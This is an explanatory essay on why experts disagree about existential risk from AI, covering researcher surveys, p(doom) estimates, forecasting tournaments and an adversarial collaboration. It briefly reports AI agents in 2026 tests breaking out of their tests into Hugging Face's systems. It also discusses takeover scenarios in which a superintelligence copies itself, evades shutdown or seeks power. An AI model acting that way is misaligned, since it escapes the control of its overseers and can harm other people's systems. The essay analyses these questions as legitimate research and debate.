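Grace argues that the bias is much smaller than that. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This subgroup result is her best evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the median, because people who have hardly considered a danger did not take a survey to warn about it. The result is less useful against the charge that the questions themselves suggested the idea, since that might most affect people with no settled view.

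Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them because he thought many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates are too high. Grace knows of only a few such cases. She has also found a bias that would make the estimates too low, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates when they did.

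Kestin and Soares surveyed a self-selected Harvard audience, and the median answer to almost the same question was around 50% even before the talk.

### One open question

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3% named existential risk.

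| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it invited | About 20,000 authors at six leading venues | 99,516 authors of online preprints, including social scientists who study AI |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Answers analysed, as a share of invitations | About 15% | About 4% |
| Task | Give a probability | Name one worry |

(UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts every survey that somebody started.)

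People most often named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). One respondent said he did not fear a rogue superintelligence, only what people would do with much less intelligent systems. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, a category that could include both people who fear extinction and people who fear that AI will mishandle benefits claims. The coders could give each answer up to three labels, so the share who named one or the other is between 4% and 7%. They might have put a fear of AI-designed plagues under "malicious use".

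In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers "our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that few researchers put existential risk first. The others may still take it seriously, just as many worried Americans name something else when Gallup asks for the country's biggest problem.

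The findings of the two surveys are also closer than the views of the people who ran them. AI Impacts asks how much concern various scenarios over the next thirty years deserve. In its fourth survey, 83% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 46% did so for powerful AI with badly set goals. False information ranked well above rogue AI in both surveys. But nearly half of researchers take rogue AI seriously when asked about it directly, which the other survey's open question could not show.

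When the UCL results first appeared, Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth AI Impacts survey is only a few months more recent. The newest poll of researchers is much smaller. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. With so few people, the margin of error is about 9 points, which doesn't account for any bias from who chose to take part.

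### Researchers and the public

Researchers expect far more good from AI than other people do. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits would match or outweigh the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults.

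Researchers and the British public disagree much less about harms. Both groups picked the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Optimism about AI is thus a poor predictor of whether someone fears a disaster. Among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

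In a survey that Elsey and Moss cite, ordinary Americans gave a median probability of around 15% to extinction from AI by 2100. The closest comparison is a 2023 figure of 5% from AI researchers, which covered a broader set of disasters within a century. The samples and questions differ too much to show how far apart the two groups are, but researchers who considered the public's fear hysterical would be unlikely to have given a figure as high as 5%.

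Researchers in the fourth AI Impacts survey disagreed about which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic. 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Most (72%) wanted more research on safety.

### Panels that ask about smaller catastrophes

Other groups have asked a wider range of experts, usually about events much less severe than extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and proven forecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit. The institute asks for dated predictions every month so that it can score them later. In late spring 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, so the estimate is at best an upper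 limit on the chance of extinction over the same period. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the panel the best attempt available and says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, though it considers the odds worryingly high.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a lower threshold than extinction. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 participants estimated how severe the harm from various risks would be over five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody adds safeguards, defined as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount a single bad hurricane can cause. The end of humanity, the subject of the article's title, would mean several thousand times as many deaths as that threshold.

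Some expert surveys do not use probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports how 111 national security professionals compared the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. A majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. This comparison is probably more useful to a minister than a percentage, though two people can give the same answer because one sees more danger and the other tolerates less. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

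### What a p(doom) means

Individuals' estimates receive more attention than any survey, and many appeared in September 2026. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say p(doom) typically refers to the probability of human extinction in the 21st century. They distinguish this from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction *given* that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Few of the circulating estimates fit either definition.

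| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | None |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None given | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given | None |
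| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None given | None |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | None given | None |

Hinton's figure is in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times), Hubinger's is in *Doomsday tech* (Prothom Alo), and Nanda's is in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Irving's figure and takes Williams's from a press report. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the last two figures.

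The seven figures average about 36%, if "over 10%" counts as 10%, but this average is not the probability of any particular event. Someone might think there is an 80% chance of transformative AI this century and a 25% chance that it would then kill everyone. Her p(doom|TAI) is 25%, her p(doom) for the century by this route is 80% × 25% = 20%, and her p(doom) for the next decade might be 2%. She could honestly give a journalist any of these numbers, and a reader who saw them under three different names would think the three people disagreed.

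Attaching a condition to an estimate has a similar effect. Williams reportedly gives 70% if governments do nothing. Someone who shared that estimate, but gave 10% if governments act and thought both equally likely, would have an unconditional estimate of 40%. To compare Williams with Hinton, one would need to know what each expects governments to do, and the published figures don't include that.

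Even if everyone used the same definition, the average would depend on whom the journalist called. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI. The makers of the series found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The AI Impacts question gives everyone the same definition, and the answers still ranged from 0% to 100%.

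Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Hinton partly agrees, saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". There is no past frequency or accepted model from which to calculate the probability. The form of the question can also change the answers enormously. Grace cites a 2023 experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. She doubts that her own respondents meant one in a million when they wrote 5%, because they could have written 0% or 1%. That seems right, but it doesn't show which format produces more accurate estimates.

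Her defence of running the surveys at all is more modest. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the surveys have shown this to be false. She also thinks that governments base decisions on guesses about AI whether they admit it or not. The numbers are useful as reports of what researchers believe, but using them to measure the danger requires a reason to trust the researchers' judgement on this subject.

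*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. The 10% result matches the researchers' latest median, but language models learn from text that people wrote, including articles about these surveys, so the match is hardly independent confirmation.

### What builders of AI know

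People who train AI systems know how they fail, how well current methods control them and how quickly they are improving. This knowledge helps them judge some steps of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, such as whether a system could acquire goals that its developers did not intend. Other steps depend on how companies compete, whether governments cooperate and how armies respond to an attack, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in these subjects. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Software did become very good at reading scans, but ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists, since the job includes more than reading scans and institutions change slowly.

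Researchers have not forecast their own field especially well either. They expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. In the fourth survey, the two dates were still 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists this sensitivity to wording among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

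Their recent errors have mostly been in one direction. In 2023 researchers thought it would take 22 years until AI could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If even a few are good enough for such a journal, the forecast was wrong by nearly two decades. The date for machines that outperform people at everything has also moved 19 years closer in eight years of surveys. (Not every forecast moved that way. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later.)

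It is tempting to conclude that researchers must be underestimating the danger as well. The conclusion needs a further assumption, which is easiest to see if a forecast for a given period is split in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives)

A researcher in 2023 might have given a 40% chance of powerful AI within twenty years and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it came, which makes the overall risk 4%. If the first number should have been 90%, the overall risk rises to 9%. But the record doesn't show whether the second number was right. If that should have been 2%, the overall risk is 1.8%, and the researcher was too worried despite badly underestimating the technology. Fast progress could raise the chance of catastrophe by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. It could also lower that chance if it came with better tools for checking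 AI systems, or with early accidents that frighten people into taking care.

The link between when researchers expect powerful AI and how much risk they see is even weaker for the general AI Impacts question, because it has no deadline. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2060 can give the same answer to whether it will ever end in disaster. The researchers seem to have answered this way in 2023. Their forecast date for machines that outperform people was 13 years earlier than in 2022, but their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

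## Why argument and evidence have not settled the dispute

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether informed people would come to agree about the danger if they had time and incentives to persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists and superforecasters together from June to October, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

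Specialists and superforecasters were closer on what AI would soon be able to do. Specialists expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a follow-up in which superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. Such misses weaken the case for deferring to the forecasters' record, though underestimating the technology doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the danger.

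Some readers blamed the format for the lack of agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next project partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together under neutral moderators. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the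 field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' time included reading essays on AI risk and questioning experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
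| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. This definition excludes an outcome in which a large population survives but is permanently powerless. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to expect an AI takeover with that outcome instead.

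The concerned group's median forecast fell by five points, but their opponents' arguments seem to have contributed little to the change. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts, and three of those six credited the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which gave anyone reassured by that attention in 2023 a reason to reconsider.

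Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end of the project each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the project, later appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

Both groups expected extremely capable AI this century, so they disagree mostly about what would happen next. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The two groups' forecasts are close over a thousand years, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The thousand-year question also covered a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being,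 so this agreement was not specifically about extinction. Still, a good part of the apparent dispute over whether AI will do terrible harm is about when it would happen. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and several objected to being called sceptics.

### Does familiarity cause worry?

Severin Field proposed that many experts are sceptical of existential risk from AI because they don't know the arguments for it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* he emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the study.

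The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that we can always switch off a badly behaved system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many people held views from both clusters. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

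Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract misreports this as only 21% having "heard of" it. Another 63% had at most heard the term. Those who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

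The cause of even this weak link is unclear. Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or worried people might be the ones who read about it. A job in AI safety could also lead to both the reading and the worry, and the few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics can argue that the concern comes from a lack of knowledge.

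Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent either a warning about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per text. In a simple comparison of the groups' final answers, a difference would have to reach about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance. The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested on the public moved opinion by less than half that. Field's experiment was therefore too small to show that reading such warnings has no effect.

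The adversarial collaboration is a better test, though a small one, of the theory that sceptics are unconvinced because they don't know the arguments. Its sceptics spent about two working weeks on the subject and could state the case for worry accurately, but their forecasts barely changed. Ignorance may well explain some experts' scepticism, but plenty of people know the arguments and remain unconvinced.

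### Facts, forecasts and causes

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where the two sides' arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion into its premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a value or a definition. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. In those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain if the others were resolved.

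| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about present facts made up nearly two fifths of what the guests said but produced less than a fifth of the root disagreements. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine, because engineers would have to keep immensely complex, self-modifying software free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance if they failed. Both think extinction is unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today.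 They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure, and examining existing systems cannot settle either question.

The sample is narrow because it includes only people one podcaster invited. The models may also have missed some conflicts over values, because speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. But the result fits the adversarial collaboration, where forecasts still looked like the main difference after two months in which concealed values could have emerged.

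Koçak and colleagues summarise the existential debate as a dispute between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists see a process that develops in ways its makers can't foresee. Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener had the same disagreement in 1960 about a program that played checkers.

### Objections and replies

A common objection to the extinction argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. Evolution gave animals the drive to survive and dominate because those without it left fewer descendants, but engineers design AI and have no reason to include such a drive. In Field's survey, 37% of respondents expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own.

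The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. This shows that self-preservation would be useful to a system with a goal, but not that training produces systems that pursue goals persistently enough to protect themselves, let alone kill people to do so. However, developers now build agents to carry out long tasks by themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry on the grounds that AI is only a tool.

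The institute asked its participants how they would react if, by 2030, researchers had published at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields showing such convergent goals. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast. One concerned participant thought such goals "not very difficult to demonstrate", while a sceptic took the examples to mean only that people would not trust AI to act independently.

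Other critics argue that people will have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and would therefore have reason to keep them alive until the whole economy ran without them, which is a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.)

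Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could do much once a superintelligence existed. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, persuade people to help it and store copies of itself in many places. Much of this follows from defining superintelligence as something that outdoes people at nearly everything. Their argument is weaker for a system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others, which is the kind that people who expect gradual progress have in mind.

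People will have choices about whether to build dangerous AI, but those who fear extinction worry about how they will choose. They see more promise in intervening early, but this would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New abilities have often appeared unexpectedly, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. A company that ignored such a request might still stop if it saw a danger itself, and Meta says it delayed a model in 2026 over safety concerns. However, a worldwide halt is much harder to arrange than one company's delay.

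A third criticism is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with familiar human failings such as carelessness, greed and weak regulation. Because we have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, these critics see little need to spend much on studying a takeover by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every failure of foresight counts as human weakness, the claim is true of every technology, so it doesn't help us understand the risk from AI in particular. They add that people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and may not be able to correct them well enough in time. They also note that experts as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

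This criticism is about where to spend money and effort. Someone can accept it completely and still expect extinction, because the fourth step of the argument is that people fail to stop a dangerous system. The more careless and greedy one thinks people are, the more likely that failure seems.

The institute's sceptics put particular weight on the number of things that would have to go wrong before 2100. Multiplying several uncertain steps gives a small number, and the last step, killing everyone, is hard even for something able to kill billions. The concerned group replied that survival is a chain as well. Suppose that 20 organisations each build a superintelligence, that each has a 95% chance of keeping its system safe, and that a single failure is fatal. The chance that everyone survives is then

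0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left this argument out of their summary of the other side's case. It may be the most important one they missed. Both calculations are valid. Which one applies depends on whether a single failure would be enough to cause extinction, and LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about that.

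Part of the gap between the groups comes from the difficulty of killing everyone, including people in remote places. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median estimate rose about tenfold, while the concerned group's rose much less. But the concerned group's median was still 32 times as high, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

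Readers of the institute's summary also argued about whether long chains of reasoning deserve any trust. One thought that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it step by step, while opponents only have to point out that it has never happened before. The first reader's point is weaker because those forecasting records may not be relevant. The average question in one large forecasting competition stayed open for 214 days, and nobody knows how well skill at such questions carries over to predictions about the year 2100.

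### Why evidence moves people so little

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people can't estimate the risk from past cases and have to choose a comparison instead. The sceptics in the institute's project started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Each group's forecast seems like common sense given its starting point.

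*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that a single probability hides this kind of ignorance. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. One person may report the lower limit and another the upper limit with exactly the same information. Forecasters may differ in a similar way if one counts only demonstrated dangers and another counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

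Experience with existing AI systems provides only limited evidence about whether stronger ones will be lethal. If a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed in causing harm, good behaviour by a weak system is almost as likely if strong systems will be lethal as if they will be harmless. Bad behaviour by a weak system is also ambiguous, because developers might fix the fault long before it matters.

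The passage of time does little to settle the dispute either. Suppose someone in 2026 sees a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years. Extinction would prove her right, but nobody would be left to record it. After one year without extinction, she should lower her estimate for the remaining years only to 19.8%. This arithmetic is correct, though a sceptic would find it infuriating that decades of safety count for so little.

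Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

Suppose researchers observe something that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A believer who starts with a 20% probability that the danger is real has odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or 43%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 3 to 999, or 0.3%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43. The sceptic would need seven such observations to pass 50%, and the believer would by then be at 99.8%. The seven would also have to be independent, because seven incidents with the same cause count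 for little more than one.

Sceptics can also expect that they probably won't change their minds much. A consistent forecast equals the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

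### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their tests. In the best-known case, they broke into Hugging Face. These events are among the closest so far to what the extinction argument predicts, but both sides can fit them into what they already believed.

People who were already worried see the incidents as early signs of loss of control. The agents took unauthorised steps and gained access to other people's computers in pursuit of a goal, despite their developers' attempts to confine them. That resembles the second and third steps of the argument on a small scale, and it happened without anyone programming the agents to be malicious. Worried people will also point out that we know only about the incidents that somebody noticed.

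To a sceptic, these incidents look like engineering faults. Developers gave agents difficult tasks, including hacking, in an environment with a security hole, and the agents used it. People noticed, contained the problem and published what they had learned. Aviation and computing became safer in the same way, which supports LeCun's claim that countermeasures follow each new danger.

The two readers start from different probabilities and also disagree about how much the incidents should change them. A worried reader might think such incidents three times as likely in a world where AI will eventually escape control as in one where it won't, which is a likelihood ratio of three. A sceptic who thinks complex new software always produces such incidents, whether or not it will ever threaten humanity, should use a ratio close to one, which leaves a 0.1% forecast almost unchanged. The ratio should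 probably be somewhat above one, because it would have been reassuring if agents had reliably stayed within their limits. A much higher ratio is hard to defend while ordinary carelessness also explains the incidents.

More detailed evidence could narrow the range, especially evidence on whether agents hide what they are doing, whether they carry on after being told to stop, and whether the behaviour returns after engineers have closed the gap. The most useful evidence would show whether more capable models do such things more or less often under the same conditions.

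Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2024, when they suggested that participants might interpret a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" according to what they already expected. A worried person might imagine a machine defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a glitch that technically counts as resistance.

### What would change their minds

The participants in the adversarial collaboration produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions, most of them with a deadline in 2030. People said how likely each event was and what they would then think of the chance of existential catastrophe. The table gives the medians if the event happens and if it doesn't. (The second figure is the institute's calculation from the participants' other answers.)

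| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if yes, if no | Concerned: if yes, if no | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1%, 0.1% | 25%, 23% | The break-in at Hugging Face would not be enough by itself |
| Developers try to disable or destroy their own costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.2%, 0.12% | 30%, 18% | Arguable |
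| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3%, 0.1% | 17%, 23% | Has not happened |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1%, 0.1% | 2%, 24% | Has not happened |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.1%, 0.1% | 6%, 32% | Open |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives extinction at least 5% | 1%, 0.02% | 28%, 17% | Open |

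The METR question narrowed the disagreement most, but only slightly. For a typical pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The finding would multiply the sceptics' odds by about ten, but they gave it only a 1% chance. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would hardly have changed their estimate, presumably because they already assumed that AI would acquire such abilities sooner or later.

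The deadly events in the third row would have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Sceptics would have become more worried, because they had expected society to prevent such events. The concerned group's median would have fallen, perhaps because a disaster that people survive might frighten governments into acting. But when the institute gave participants only ten minutes to answer a similar question, the concerned group's median had risen to 37%. If careful people can't settle whether a disaster would raise or lower humanity's chances of long-term survival, it is not surprising that break-ins without any deaths have not produced agreement.

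On the second question, determined sceptics and worriers could disagree about whether the agents in the 2026 incidents were seeking power, and whether stopping a test amounts to disabling a system. Even a clear yes would have left the median sceptic's estimate at 0.2%.

AI's abilities have advanced faster than many participants expected, but they had not treated such progress as a crux. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. If the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 hold up and meet the question's terms, this happened years ahead of the deadline. According to the participants' own forecasts, such a result should have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.12% and lowered the median concerned participant's from about 24% to 20%. The answers to two other questions, one about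 economic growth and one about compulsory testing of AI models before release, would not have changed either median.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried, but would not change their views if leading alignment researchers became much calmer. The concerned group would respond strongly to a change of mind among the alignment researchers and less to one among the superforecasters. This can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something, but it also means that each side is waiting for its own members to change their minds first.

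## Social explanations for the persistence of the fear

Participants in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, so some critics look for causes outside the arguments. They point to a movement that pays people to study the danger, companies that benefit when their products seem powerful, and stories about the end of the world in films and religion. Each explains part of the record, but funding and marketing don't explain Samuel Butler's 1863 letter. He wrote it while farming sheep in New Zealand, with no donors and no product to advertise.

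### Donors, forums and careers

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University treat the people who work on catastrophic risk from AI as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Their paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines the group's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

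The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing the danger. She takes a job building language models and in her free time reads safety research posted by forum members. Most of the people she learns from already accept the premise she started with, though nobody deceives her. The summary of the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes a community sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency".

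Money helps to keep the community going. Much of it comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many projects through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. The largest donor now is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, and discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has hired people from the AI companies and from organisations close to these donors. Many researchers in the San Francisco area also live with or date one another.

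A close-knit group of researchers can misread its evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on "scheming" AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who were fond of their apes saw sentences in signs that were often imitations of the trainer. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of rogue AI seriously, but they worry that people who already expect it will over-interpret odd outputs in the same way, and they want stricter experiments.

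Selection also makes agreement within the field weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 1,000 students read *Superintelligence* and 50 find it convincing enough to change careers. A survey of the field ten years later would find nearly everyone convinced, although 95% of the readers did not find the book convincing enough to change careers.

It is unclear how uniform the AI safety community is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, many of whom thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected and found the field split on many important questions. Still, people who chose to work on AI safety can disagree about a great deal without doubting that the work is needed.

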